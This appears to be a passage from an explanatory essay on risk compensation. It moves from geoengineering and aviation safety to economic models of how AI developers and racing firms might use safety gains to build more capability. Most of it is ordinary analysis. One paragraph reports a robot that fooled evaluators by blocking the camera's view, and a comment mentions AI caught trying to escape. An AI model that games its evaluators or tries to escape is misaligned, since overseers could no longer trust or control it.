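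Experiments with the public mostly do not support this worry. Christine Merk and two colleagues told some of more than 650 participants in Germany about spraying particles, then let all the participants pay to reduce carbon emissions. Those told about the technology paid for more reductions than the others did. They may have thought that climate change must be serious if scientists were considering such a drastic response. But how the technology is described seems to matter. Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues found that Americans supported emission cuts less after reading about geoengineering as a major solution than after reading less optimistic descriptions.

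Talbot Andrews and two colleagues ran a game in which one player, acting as a policymaker, chose whether to use geoengineering, and the others chose how much to contribute to reducing a simulated climate risk. The other players kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to stop, and so held back a measure that would have helped everyone. As with face masks, wrongly predicting risk compensation can delay useful protection.

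These policymakers were volunteers in a game. There is little direct evidence about real ones, who have a stronger motive to compensate because cutting emissions costs voters money now. Economic models generally predict that a government with access to cheap geoengineering would cut emissions less, but this follows from assuming that the government decides by weighing costs and benefits. Any extra emissions would also cause harm that reflecting sunlight does not prevent, such as ocean acidification.

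### Aviation and other lasting safety gains

Organizations do not always cancel out their safety gains by taking more risks. Commercial aviation is a good example. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that airline passengers worldwide had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying per boarding in 1968–1977 and a 1 in 13.7 million chance in 2018–2022, a fall of about 97%.

Total deaths also depend on how much people fly:

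expected deaths = boardings × risk per boarding

Boardings grew roughly tenfold between the early 1970s and just before the COVID-19 pandemic. With ten times as many boardings at one thirty-ninth of the risk, expected deaths fall by about 74%, compared with 97% if boardings had not grown. If better safety had caused all the growth in flying, the offset would be 1 − (74 ÷ 97), or about 24%. The true figure is probably much lower, because cheaper tickets and rising incomes explain much of the growth. The extra flights also benefit the people who take them.

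Airlines have used some safety improvements to operate more efficiently. American rules once kept most twin-engine airliners within an hour's flight of an airport, in case an engine failed. From 1985, as engines became more reliable, regulators allowed approved airlines to fly them up to two hours away, and later three. More accurate altimeters also let controllers halve the vertical distance between aircraft at high altitude. In both cases, regulators first required evidence of the improvement. The risk per flight continued to fall even though airlines compensated in these ways.

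Rasmussen groups aircraft accidents with other medium-sized disasters, where people improve safety by studying each accident. Crashes are rare and serious enough to be investigated thoroughly, but not so rare that engineers must rely entirely on predictions. He puts nuclear meltdowns in another group because society cannot wait for enough meltdowns to learn how to prevent them.

American nuclear power stations became more reliable after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Their output rose from less than 60% of the maximum to about 90%, and the number of significant safety incidents per reactor fell. Operators set up an industry body to inspect one another's plants, and the federal regulator became stricter. Safety and output improved together partly because an unplanned shutdown costs the owner a lot of money. Serious accidents are too rare for these figures to show how much the probability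 of one changed.

Business pressure can compromise safety even in aviation, despite the industry's safety record. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how such pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new system in its 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that the system's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety, although the airliner's version differed in ways that pilots did not know about. Two 737 MAX crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killed 346 people.

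### When an organization compensates more than a person would

A company has a strong motive to compensate when a safer process lets it sell more, and much less when accidents interrupt production, as at a nuclear power station. The same company can face both incentives. A ferry operator loses money if a ship sinks but earns a little more on every voyage that leaves early, so a manager with a yearly target may focus more on the schedule than on the risk of sinking. The owners of an insured bank have even less reason to limit risk.

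Outside regulators help only if they can learn about the danger and stop the activity. NASA's external safety panel was independent, but it visited infrequently and depended on engineers to identify serious problems. Boeing's regulator had delegated much of the approval of the 737 MAX to the company's employees. Aviation regulators had more success with twin-engine flights, which they allowed to go farther from an airport only after airlines showed that their engines were reliable.

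Reporting systems give an organization information that no single member has. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes and hazards confidentially, with some protection from penalties, through a system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. Others can then correct a problem before it causes a crash. Reports are of limited use, however, when reviewers have already decided that a fault is normal, as happened when NASA's own shuttle staff reported faults.

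Competition can weaken those who are supposed to set limits. Rasmussen describes how competition neutralised insurers and national authorities during the shipping slump of the 1980s, while owners influenced the societies that certified their ships. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from a new Airbus model. A common rule can relieve this pressure, since an airline loses less by following an expensive safety requirement if its competitors must follow it too.

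Kroll and colleagues see rushed work, weak internal controls and short-term financial thinking throughout the technology industry, and argue that AI developers should learn from these disasters. They argue by analogy and do not measure how AI companies respond to a safety gain. The historical cases suggest that an organization is most likely to compensate more than an individual when its managers profit from output, other people suffer the accidents, and nobody outside can make it stop. However, the cases differ in too many ways to show how much each of these conditions matters.

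## When a single AI developer would use up a safety gain

The historical cases differ in too many ways to show what makes an organization compensate, but a mathematical model lets researchers change one condition at a time. Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) models a single AI developer with no rivals. Trammell did not claim to know whether the effect would be large or small in AI. Nobody has fitted his model to data, so it can show which assumptions lead to a backfire but not how likely one is.

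### The developer's choice

People outside the company first do an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. The AI either causes an existential catastrophe immediately or turns out to be safe, and the probability of survival is

survival = exp(−C ÷ S)

More capability lowers the probability of survival, and more safety work raises it. Trammell sets C to zero at the highest level of capability that poses no risk of catastrophe, so a developer at zero is certain to survive and can still sell useful, harmless products.

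If all goes well, the developer's payoff is C + k. A catastrophe is worth zero, so k measures how much better life without the risky AI is than a catastrophe. The developer chooses C to maximize its expected payoff:

exp(−C ÷ S) × (C + k)

A small increase in C raises the payoff by a proportion 1 ÷ (C + k) for each unit, and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1 ÷ S. The developer keeps adding capability until the two are equal, which happens when

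C = S − k

If S is less than k, even a little risk costs more than it brings in, so the developer stays at zero. Otherwise, putting this choice of C into the first formula gives

survival = exp(−(1 − k ÷ S))

If k is zero, the probability of survival is exp(−1), or about 37%, however much safety work anyone does. When S doubles, the developer doubles C, which offsets 100% of the safety gain. The textbook model of driving intensity gave the same result, also because of the formula chosen for preferences.

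If k is positive, which Trammell considers more typical, further safety work increases risk once S exceeds k. For example, if k is 1, the developer takes no risk when S is 1, and survival is certain. When S is 2, the developer chooses a C of 1, and the probability of survival falls to 0.61. When S is 4, it chooses a C of 3, and the probability falls to 0.47. If the developer had kept C at 1 when S rose from 2 to 4, risk would have fallen by 17 percentage points. Instead, risk rises by 13 points, so the offset is about 178%.

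The developer's choice makes sense by its own standards. Its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.21 and then to 1.89, because the larger reward outweighs the lower chance of receiving it. People who share little of that reward, or who care mostly about survival, are worse off.

In this version, safety work raises the chance of survival only if k is negative, meaning the developer considers life without the AI worse than a catastrophe. Such a developer takes so much risk at the start that it adds capability more slowly than safety improves.

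### Capability at a lower price

Trammell explains the result by treating risk as the price of capability. When S is 2, a C of 1 carries a 39% chance of catastrophe. When S is 4, a C of 2 carries the same chance. Safety work has lowered the price of capability, and people usually buy more of something when its price falls.

The developer could also use part of the safety gain to improve the odds of survival. Trammell compares the developer to a shopper who buys carrots, which stand for capability, and potatoes, which stand for survival. When carrots become cheaper, she spends some of the saving on potatoes if she likes a certain ratio of the two in her stew. If she finds them interchangeable, she buys more carrots and fewer potatoes.

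When k is zero, survival and capability are worth nothing without each other, and the developer responds to a safety gain by adding just enough capability to keep the chance of survival constant. When k is positive, survival has some value even without capability, so the two are partly interchangeable. In the example where k is 1, doubling S halves the risk added by each extra unit of capability. The developer then adds capability until C + 1 has doubled from 2 to 4. This means C has tripled from 1 to 3 while safety work has only doubled, so the chance of survival falls.

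Aviation illustrates how a safety improvement can increase total deaths. Trammell argues that if aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and fewer people would die in crashes. Joseph Carlsmith had similarly argued in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that people would adjust their use of AI to how safe it was. Making aircraft safe enough to use created a risk that hardly anyone had faced before. Later improvements greatly reduced the risk per flight, but the model so far cannot reproduce that reduction.

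### When capability has limited value

Trammell's basic model assumes that a developer can always gain more by choosing a higher C. In reality, more capable systems cost more to build and run, so even a developer with no safety worries would stop somewhere. Suppose that C cannot exceed 3, and k is still 1:

| Safety work S | C without a limit | Survival without a limit | C with a limit of 3 | Survival with a limit of 3 |
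|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

With the limit, survival follows a U-shaped curve as S increases. It falls until S reaches 4, when the developer has as much capability as it wants. After that, survival rises because the developer no longer responds to further safety work by adding capability. Trammell considers the sudden change at 4 unrealistic and expects that a developer near its limit would still respond a little.

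The limit may help explain why compensation varies so much between activities. Racing drivers can win by going slightly faster, so fear of crashing keeps them well below the speed they would otherwise choose. An airline would gain little by flying recklessly even if crashes were not a concern. Heroin kills fewer people than alcohol because its danger keeps most people away, and Trammell suspects that if it were made exactly as safe as alcohol, it would eventually kill more. This is a thought experiment, and the laws against heroin also limit its use.

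In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) shows how much the limit matters. He asks how long a society should use an AI that increases consumption by 10% a year but might end the world. If people's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, which has no upper limit, his problem has the same form as Trammell's. C is the growth rate times the number of years of use, S is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, and k is about 6, based on how much Americans pay to reduce their risk of death.

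With a yearly risk of 2%, S is 0.10 ÷ 0.02 = 5. This is less than k, so the society should not use the AI at all, and the total risk is zero. If safety work halves the yearly risk to 1%, S is 10 and the best C is 4, which means 40 years of use. The total risk is then 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33%.

Jones also considers people whose satisfaction levels off as they get richer. Under a standard formula for such preferences, when the yearly risk is halved, the society uses the AI for only 4.5 years, and the total risk is 4%. As the yearly risk falls further, the total first rises, to about 5% at a yearly risk of 0.5%, and then falls, to less than 3% at 0.1%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that a planner with this kind of preference tolerates very little existential risk, even for much faster growth.

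Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up", and he models what is best for a whole society, not what a company would do. He also finds that a society might accept a large existential risk if AI extended people's lives, even when the satisfaction from consumption levels off, because longer lives and survival are the same kind of benefit. A developer that expects its AI to cure most diseases could therefore still have a lot to gain from more capability.

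### The dangerous valley

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) described a similar concern before Trammell's essay and called it the dangerous valley problem. A developer won't deploy a very badly aligned system, because a disaster would hurt the developer too. A very well aligned system is mostly safe to deploy. Between these levels of alignment, deployment can be good for the developer and bad for everyone else.

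Suppose that deploying a system earns its developer $10 billion and brings customers another $10 billion in benefits. A catastrophe would cost the developer $20 billion and other people $180 billion. The developer gains on average if the chance of catastrophe is below 50%, but society gains only if it is below 10%. Alignment work that reduces the chance from 60% to 40% leads the developer to deploy a system that harms society on average. If the work reduces it to 5%, society gains from the deployment too.

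Guest and colleagues' valley depends on harm that the developer does not pay for, so a rule that made developers pay for all the harm they caused would remove it. The rule would not necessarily remove Trammell's valley, because his developer already bears the full loss in a catastrophe and still accepts a lower chance of survival for a larger reward.

*Machines of Faithful Obedience* treats partial success in alignment as more worrying than total failure, because developers might deploy the AI and discover dangerous flaws too late. A commenter replied that companies in an aggressive race might deploy AI even after catching it trying to escape. If they would deploy a badly aligned system anyway, making it somewhat safer would not be what led them to deploy it.

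*AI Safety* (2024) takes the concern further with the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher and the fall is worse. The argument depends on the fall being certain, because chalk may be worth having if it gives her a reasonable chance of reaching the top. Trammell's argument doesn't depend on this certainty, because even a well-protected developer can choose to add more risk.

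### How capability and safety combine

The formula for survival also matters. Trammell's results depend on the ratio of capability to safety work, so doubling both leaves the risk unchanged. He shows that a different curve, 1 − C² ÷ S, also gives a full offset when k is zero, with survival fixed at two-thirds. When k is 1, this curve still produces a backfire, but a milder one, with survival falling from 0.89 to 0.80 and then 0.75 as S rises from 1 to 5 and then 16.

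He also mentions a very different curve, S ÷ (C + S). If S is even slightly above k, the developer's expected payoff keeps rising with C, so the developer would push capability as far as it could, making catastrophe almost certain. No sensible developer would do this, so a model without a limit on capability can give absurd results.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of two firms, risk depends on how far capability exceeds safety, not on their ratio. This can remove the backfire for a single developer too. Suppose that survival is certain while C is no greater than S, and is otherwise

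survival = exp(−(C − S)² ÷ 2)

With k at 1, raising S from 1 to 4 leads the developer to raise C from 1.41 to 4.19, but survival still improves from 0.92 to 0.98. The developer uses up 22% of the expected risk reduction, whereas under Trammell's formula the safety gain backfires. The developer can take most of the benefit as extra capability without going much further past the safe level. The claim that safety work backfires therefore depends on which formula is closer to the truth for advanced AI, and the evidence cannot yet settle that.

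*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) questions another assumption, that halting technological progress is perfectly safe. If dangerous technology already exists, progress could reduce total risk by producing solutions sooner, or by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. Some of the capability a developer adds after a safety gain could then reduce other dangers.

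### When the developer misjudges its safety work

People often worry about risk compensation because they think a protected person will overestimate the protection. In Trammell's model, overestimating safety always leads the developer to take too much risk, but does not always change how it responds to an improvement. Suppose that k is zero and S rises from 1 to 2:

| The developer's belief about safety work | C before | C after | True survival before | True survival after |
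|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Twice as effective as it really is, at every level | 2 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Each doubling reduces danger fourfold | 1 | 4 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Each doubling reduces danger by a factor of 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

A developer that always believes safety work is twice as effective as it is faces much more danger than a well-informed one. But both double C when S doubles, so both have an offset of 100%. The response grows only when the developer overestimates how much the latest improvement achieved, as in the third row, and shrinks when the developer underestimates it.

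*Notes on risk compensation* adds in a footnote that S must be high enough for the developer to choose some risky capability under both the true and the perceived formulas. Otherwise, an overconfident developer may start taking risks while a well-informed one would stay at zero.

A commenter argued that developers and safety researchers want similar things but disagree about the size of the risk. Trammell accepted that this might divide them more than their preferences do. But if the two sides' estimates of the risk differ by a constant factor, as in the second row, the model works the same way for both.

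Guest and colleagues describe several ways a developer could overestimate a safety gain. A system might only appear aligned. In one experiment, human evaluators rewarded a robot for grasping an object, and it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it seemed to succeed. A technique might also work on current systems but fail on more capable ones. Some companies might publicize safety work mainly to improve their reputation, which would make it harder for everyone to tell what works.

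In the model, a rise in confidence without any real improvement is a pure loss. If a developer with an S of 1 comes to believe its S is 2, it doubles C, and survival falls from 0.37 to 0.14. Correcting such a belief would be useful but is difficult because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger, as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Developers could be overestimating or underestimating the reduction.

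Trammell suggests that the safest improvement would be one whose benefit the developer underestimates. The extreme case is an improvement the developer doesn't know about, which resembles Evans's invisible road-safety changes. But a developer usually has to know about a safety technique to use it.

### Whether fear is holding the developer back

A developer responds to a safety gain by taking more risk only if fear of a catastrophe is keeping it below the capability it would otherwise choose. A commenter on Trammell's essay called such holding back "meaningful restraint" and doubted that it existed in AI. If developers are already going as fast as they can, safety work cannot make them go faster, so its full benefit remains.

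This can be true even when the danger is extreme. Suppose a developer sees no risk and chooses the maximum C of 3, although S is only 1, so survival is 0.05. Doubling S raises survival to 0.22, because C is already at its limit and can't rise to offset the gain. Safety work can therefore do the most good when the developer is reckless.

Trammell agreed that there was little restraint in 2024, when AI systems were "neither very capable nor very dangerous". He thought this could change if developers could build systems that offered enormous benefits but posed large risks. Fear might then lead them to build far less capable systems than they wanted, and better safety could lead to a large increase in capability. There were signs of partial restraint by late 2026. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed training its next flagship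 model, and Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed one model while releasing others.

The commenter's objection and Trammell's reply are compatible because they concern different times. Safety work done while developers are going at full speed reduces risk at first. But some of it may still be useful years later, when it could contribute to a backfire by making a developer less afraid of a much more powerful system.

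### How quickly the developer responds

The model also assumes that the developer sees the safety work before choosing C. If the developer chose first and outsiders then added safety work, the developer could not compensate and the chance of survival would rise. Trammell thinks real situations fall between these cases, because people respond to each other's work after a delay.

In the example where k is 1 and S rises from 2 to 4, the chance of catastrophe is 39% before the safety improvement. It falls to 22% if the developer deploys the system it had already planned, but rises to 53% once the developer chooses a new level of capability. Someone who measured only the drop to 22% would conclude that the safety work had succeeded. Trammell warns that a researcher who sees no change in capability a month after publishing a safety paper may be drawing that conclusion too early.

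Deploying an existing system more widely can be quicker than building a much more capable one. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had restarted training its most advanced models after tightening security, though returning to earlier plans is weaker evidence of compensation than taking on new risk. Written rules could also speed up a developer's response to a safety gain. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI's policy requires evidence of alignment throughout training. If such a rule lets training continue as soon as the evidence is good enough, a safety gain could lead to more capability without anyone feeling bolder, much as a levee's accreditation ends the flood insurance requirement.

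### Safety work that reveals risk

Some safety research assesses how dangerous a system is without making it safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) distinguishes progress in safety from risk evaluation, which tracks how capable a system is and how much capability its developer can handle safely. It says that much AI safety research is risk evaluation. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* and treats restraint as a separate requirement.

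The commenter who doubted that developers were holding back also argued that this research could help them agree on how large the risks were. Trammell welcomed the point because such work need not reduce the risk of adding capability. Suppose again that k is 1, and a developer believes S is 4 when it is 2. The developer chooses a C of 3, and the chance of survival is 0.22. If it learns the true value from a test, it reduces C to 1 and the chance of survival rises to 0.61, even though S is still 2.

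But an evaluation can also show that a developer has underestimated S. If S is really 4 and the developer believes it is 2, a correct test leads the developer to raise C from 1 to 3, and survival falls from 0.78 to 0.47. Risk evaluation makes a developer more cautious only when the developer had been overconfident.

Trammell also favours safety work that protects the moderately capable systems a developer will deploy anyway, without making much more capable systems safer. This makes staying at a moderate level relatively more attractive. But Guest and colleagues warn that such work can create false confidence if people assume it will also protect future systems. Its value therefore depends on the developer understanding which systems it protects. A policy that improved safety and capped capability would depend less on that understanding, because the developer could not respond by going beyond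 the cap.

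## How competition between developers changes the response

Competition can lead a developer to compensate for a safety gain even if it would rather not take more risk, because it may lose its lead if rivals use the same gain to build more capable systems. A developer with no rivals can keep as much of the gain as it likes. Racing drivers faced the same competitive pressure after head and neck restraints became compulsory. Nobody has measured this effect among AI developers, so the evidence consists of mathematical models and one experiment with members of the public.

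### The safety-performance trade-off

Robert Trager and four colleagues modelled this problem in a 2022 working paper, and the research group Modeling Cooperation turned the model into an interactive web app. The model is based on the safety-performance trade-off, the limit on how much performance a developer can get at each level of safety. A company that accepts a higher risk of disaster can build a more capable system and earns more if no disaster happens.

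Suppose researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and explain it to every company. Each level of performance then carries less risk. A company could keep its performance the same and be safer, or offer more performance at its old level of risk. If its rivals choose more performance, it will lose business unless it does the same.

These invented figures give the chance of a disaster at three levels of performance, with each breakthrough halving the risk:

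| Performance | Before | After one breakthrough | After two breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| 60 | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 70 | 20% | 10% | 5% |

Two competing companies each offer a performance of 60, because competition pushes performance up until the risk reaches 10%, the most either will accept. After the first breakthrough, both raise performance to 70. The risk is still 10%, so the offset is 100%.

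Now suppose going beyond 70 would be too expensive for either company. Trager and his colleagues call such a limit a performance boundary. When the second breakthrough arrives, the companies have no practical way to turn it into more performance, so the risk falls to 5%.

As with a single developer whose capability is limited, safety research may help most when companies care least about safety, since they are probably already at the limit of what they can build. Companies that are somewhat cautious stay below that limit, and a small safety gain may only encourage them to move closer to it. If a breakthrough raises the limit by helping researchers develop more powerful technology, some compensation will return, though Modeling Cooperation expects less of it than among companies far below the limit.

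The model can produce a backfire, but Modeling Cooperation considers this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". A backfire requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for deciding which company wins. An offset of up to 100% needs fewer special assumptions.

### How a safety gain can backfire in a race

In the unpublished draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) took backfire more seriously. They modelled two states racing to deploy a risky technology and noted that companies can face similar pressures.

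Each player has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In each period, it can wait or deploy a version of the technology that its knowledge allows it to build. Full use means deploying the most capable version the player can build. Partial use means deploying the version one level below that, which is less likely to win the race but safer because the player understands it better. A player at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without danger. Until then, each player has a fixed chance of reaching the next level in each period, so waiting makes the technology safer but gives the rival time to win.

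A player scores 0 for winning and −e for losing, and both players score −1 if there is a disaster. Stafford and his co-authors call e enmity, and it lies between 0 and 1. With an enmity of 0.3, a player who is certain to lose would accept up to a 30% chance of disaster to be sure of winning if no disaster happens.

In their main example, one player starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. Partial use has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. The researchers vary the risk of full use and look for an equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing only its own strategy. If there are several, they choose the one with the lowest overall risk.

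With an enmity of 0.3, if full use has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, neither player deploys anything while one is ahead, and both choose partial use if the laggard catches up at level 2. When that chance is between about 17% and 20%, the leader chooses partial use while ahead and the laggard waits, but both switch to full use if they tie. Below about 17%, both choose full use throughout.

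Working through the draft's formulas gives the chance that the whole race ends in disaster:

| Disaster risk of each full use | Whole race, enmity 0.3 | Whole race, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 8% |
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |

When enmity is 0.3, a safety gain that reduces the risk of full use from 25% to 15% quadruples the overall risk of the race, from 4% to 16%. Nobody was choosing full use before the gain, so making it safer would have prevented no disasters if the players had kept their strategies. All of the added risk comes from the change in their behaviour. Even if researchers make full use as safe as partial use, at 5%, the race is slightly more dangerous than it was before any safety gain.

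The same gain, from 25% to 15%, helps when enmity is 0.6, because the players fear losing so much that they already choose full use when its risk is 25% and still do at 15%. The risk of the whole race falls from 27% to 16%. The players switch strategies at higher levels of risk, about 31% and 34% by the same formulas, so a gain from 40% to 25% would backfire. Safety gains start to help sooner when enmity is high because the players abandon caution sooner. Even so, greater enmity never makes the race safer in this model.

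The size of the jump probably depends on how many choices the players have. When there are only a few versions of the technology, a small safety gain can move a player straight from a cautious choice to a reckless one. Companies can usually make smaller adjustments, such as releasing a system to more customers, so their total risk might change more gradually. The players also know every probability exactly, and they can't speed up their research by spending more on it.

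Stafford and his co-authors found the same pattern in versions of their model where a disaster mainly hurts the player who caused it, where more than two players compete, and where even the highest knowledge level carries some risk.

They suggest that researchers might sometimes delay sharing small safety improvements to the most powerful technologies until they can reduce the risk substantially. Another option is to make a less powerful version safer, so players have more reason to choose it. Trammell favoured a similar approach for a single developer. Delay makes sense only if fear is holding the players back, because otherwise it leaves everyone exposed to a risk the improvement could have reduced.

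### When safety progress encourages restraint

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds, more encouragingly, that faster safety progress can help competing firms slow down. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to a top speed of 1. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk of disaster while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

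Racing means always developing at top speed. Pacing means keeping level with the threshold once a firm reaches it. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability rises. In the simplest version, the hazard, or rate at which disasters occur, is the same at any distance above the threshold. The outcome then depends on two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

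upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms race. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Between the cutoffs, either can be an equilibrium, and what each firm does depends on what it expects the other to do.

The lower cutoff comes from comparing both firms racing with both firms pacing. Racing makes profits grow faster by (1 − g) × (α − β), so it is worthwhile if the hazard is smaller than that. The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race anyway. If the leader slows down for a while, it avoids the hazard but gives up (1 − g) × α in growth.

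Suppose that α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, with time measured in years:

| Speed of safety progress | Yearly hazard above the threshold | Lower and upper cutoffs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 5% and 10% | Racing |
| 0.7 | 4% | 3% and 6% | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 4% | 1% and 2% | Pacing |
| 0.5 | 12% | 5% and 10% | Pacing |

Speeding up safety progress from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the firms switch from racing to pacing, because keeping level with the threshold then means giving up less growth. But lowering the hazard from 12% to 4% a year, with safety progress held at 0.5, makes them switch from pacing, which has no risk, to racing, which exposes them to the 4% hazard. This is a backfire like the one in Stafford and colleagues' model.

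The two models are compatible because a safety gain can mean different things. Research can raise the level of capability firms can safely build, so that they give up less by showing restraint, or it can make exceeding that level less dangerous, so that they risk less by being reckless. Stafford and his co-authors studied the second kind, and kept the players' chance of learning the next level fixed in their example. For AI, a method that reliably aligns the next generation of systems might raise the safe level, while a better way to contain a misaligned system might reduce the danger of exceeding it. Real research could do both, and nobody knows how to measure which effect is larger.

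A single breakthrough could also raise the threshold suddenly. Two pacing firms at the old threshold would then race to the new one and start pacing again. They would use the whole gain to become more capable, without adding any risk.

A safety breakthrough could even make firms more careful. Suppose two equally capable firms are willing to pace, g is 0.7 and the hazard is 4%, so racing and pacing are both possible. Under the model's formulas, the firms will pause above the threshold only if safety research can catch up within about 13 months. If it is two years behind, they keep racing. A breakthrough worth a year of progress would cut that gap to one year and lead both firms to pause, so the offset would be negative.

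Faster safety progress does not always end racing. If the hazard starts at zero and rises gradually as firms move further above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety progress is almost as fast as the firms' top speed. In the model, the firms' decisions do not affect the speed of safety progress.

Pacing also depends on whether each firm can see the other's work. If a firm can hide its new systems until it deploys them, it can build a lead before its rival responds. With g at 0.7 and a hazard of 4%, the model's formulas imply that the firms can sustain pacing if systems stay hidden for no more than about 4.8 years. If the hazard falls to 3.2%, the limit drops to about 10 months. A modest reduction in the hazard could therefore make pacing much more vulnerable to secrecy, even though the firms would still prefer it to a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests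 that outside evaluators could help by tracking the firms' internal systems.

### An experiment with paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them to compete in a simple race. Each participant played a company developing a technology and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last.

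The player who had moved further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was

maximum risk × share of rounds played Unsafe

so a player who chose Unsafe half the time under a maximum risk of 60% had a 30% chance of losing the money after a win. Different groups of participants played with maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%.

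Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Among the 338 participants in the main regressions, the average share of Unsafe choices after the first round was 56% in both groups. Each person's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices in the race either.

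The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the first two groups. The 10% group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference between the groups was just statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not in the main regressions. One caption in the paper reverses the direction of the difference, but the table of averages shows more Unsafe play at 10%. Some of the difference could be a selection effect, because the groups took part at different times and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but 23% of the 60% group.

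If the difference was real, the offset was still very small. A winner with the average share of Unsafe choices had about a 33.5% chance of a setback in the 60% group and 6.4% in the 10% group. If people in the 10% group had played like those in the 60% group, their chance would have been 5.6%. The offset is

1 − (27.1 ÷ 27.9) = 3%

This estimate is rough because it uses the average for all players, and winners tended to choose Unsafe more often than losers. Risk compensation is still unlikely to have offset much of the protection in this game.

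The result does not transfer easily to AI companies. Each participant saw only one level of risk, so nobody experienced a safety improvement and then decided how to respond. With only a few pounds at stake, participants may not have felt the kind of caution that a safety improvement could reduce. A setback also hurt only the winner, whereas in the models above a disaster hurts both sides.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition matters. But in analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance, the rival's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. The odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high after the rival had chosen it. This could mean that recklessness spreads between players, but the analysis can't establish cause, because both players' choices depended on what had happened earlier in the race.

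The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this result was statistically significant (p = 0.048) only when the researchers accounted for the player's first move. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though that result was not significant at the 5% level.

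A model by Stafford and colleagues suggests that only some laggards become reckless. In it, a player that is behind takes dangerous shortcuts if losing would be very bad for it and its less advanced technology still has a good chance of winning. If it then catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so the race becomes less dangerous. A laggard with little to lose, or almost no chance of winning, waits instead. A safety gain that only the leader can use might therefore lead a capable rival to take more risk, even if the leader remains careful. Neither the model's examples nor the experiment tested this directly.

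### When only cautious developers adopt safety work

Safety research could also make a race more dangerous without leading any developer to take more risk. Suppose researchers show that AI companies need additional tests and safeguards, but no law requires them. Cautious companies adopt them, which takes time and computing power, while reckless companies skip them and move ahead. The reckless companies may then attract more investment and use their better systems to speed up their research, which would widen the gap.

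For example, a cautious company and a reckless one might each have a 50% chance of building the most powerful system. The chance of a disaster is 10% if the cautious company gets there first and 30% if the reckless one does, so the total risk is

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%

A new safeguard halves the cautious company's risk to 5%, but the delay reduces its chance of winning to 20%. The total risk is now

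0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%

The total risk has risen even though the cautious company has become safer and the reckless one has not changed. The safeguard would still have reduced the total risk if the cautious company's chance of winning had stayed above 40%.

If a cautious company falls behind its competitors because it uses a safeguard, that isn't risk compensation, because nobody has taken more risk in response to feeling safer. Requiring every company to adopt the safeguard would remove this disadvantage, but it would not by itself prevent risk compensation, because all the companies could respond by building more capable systems.

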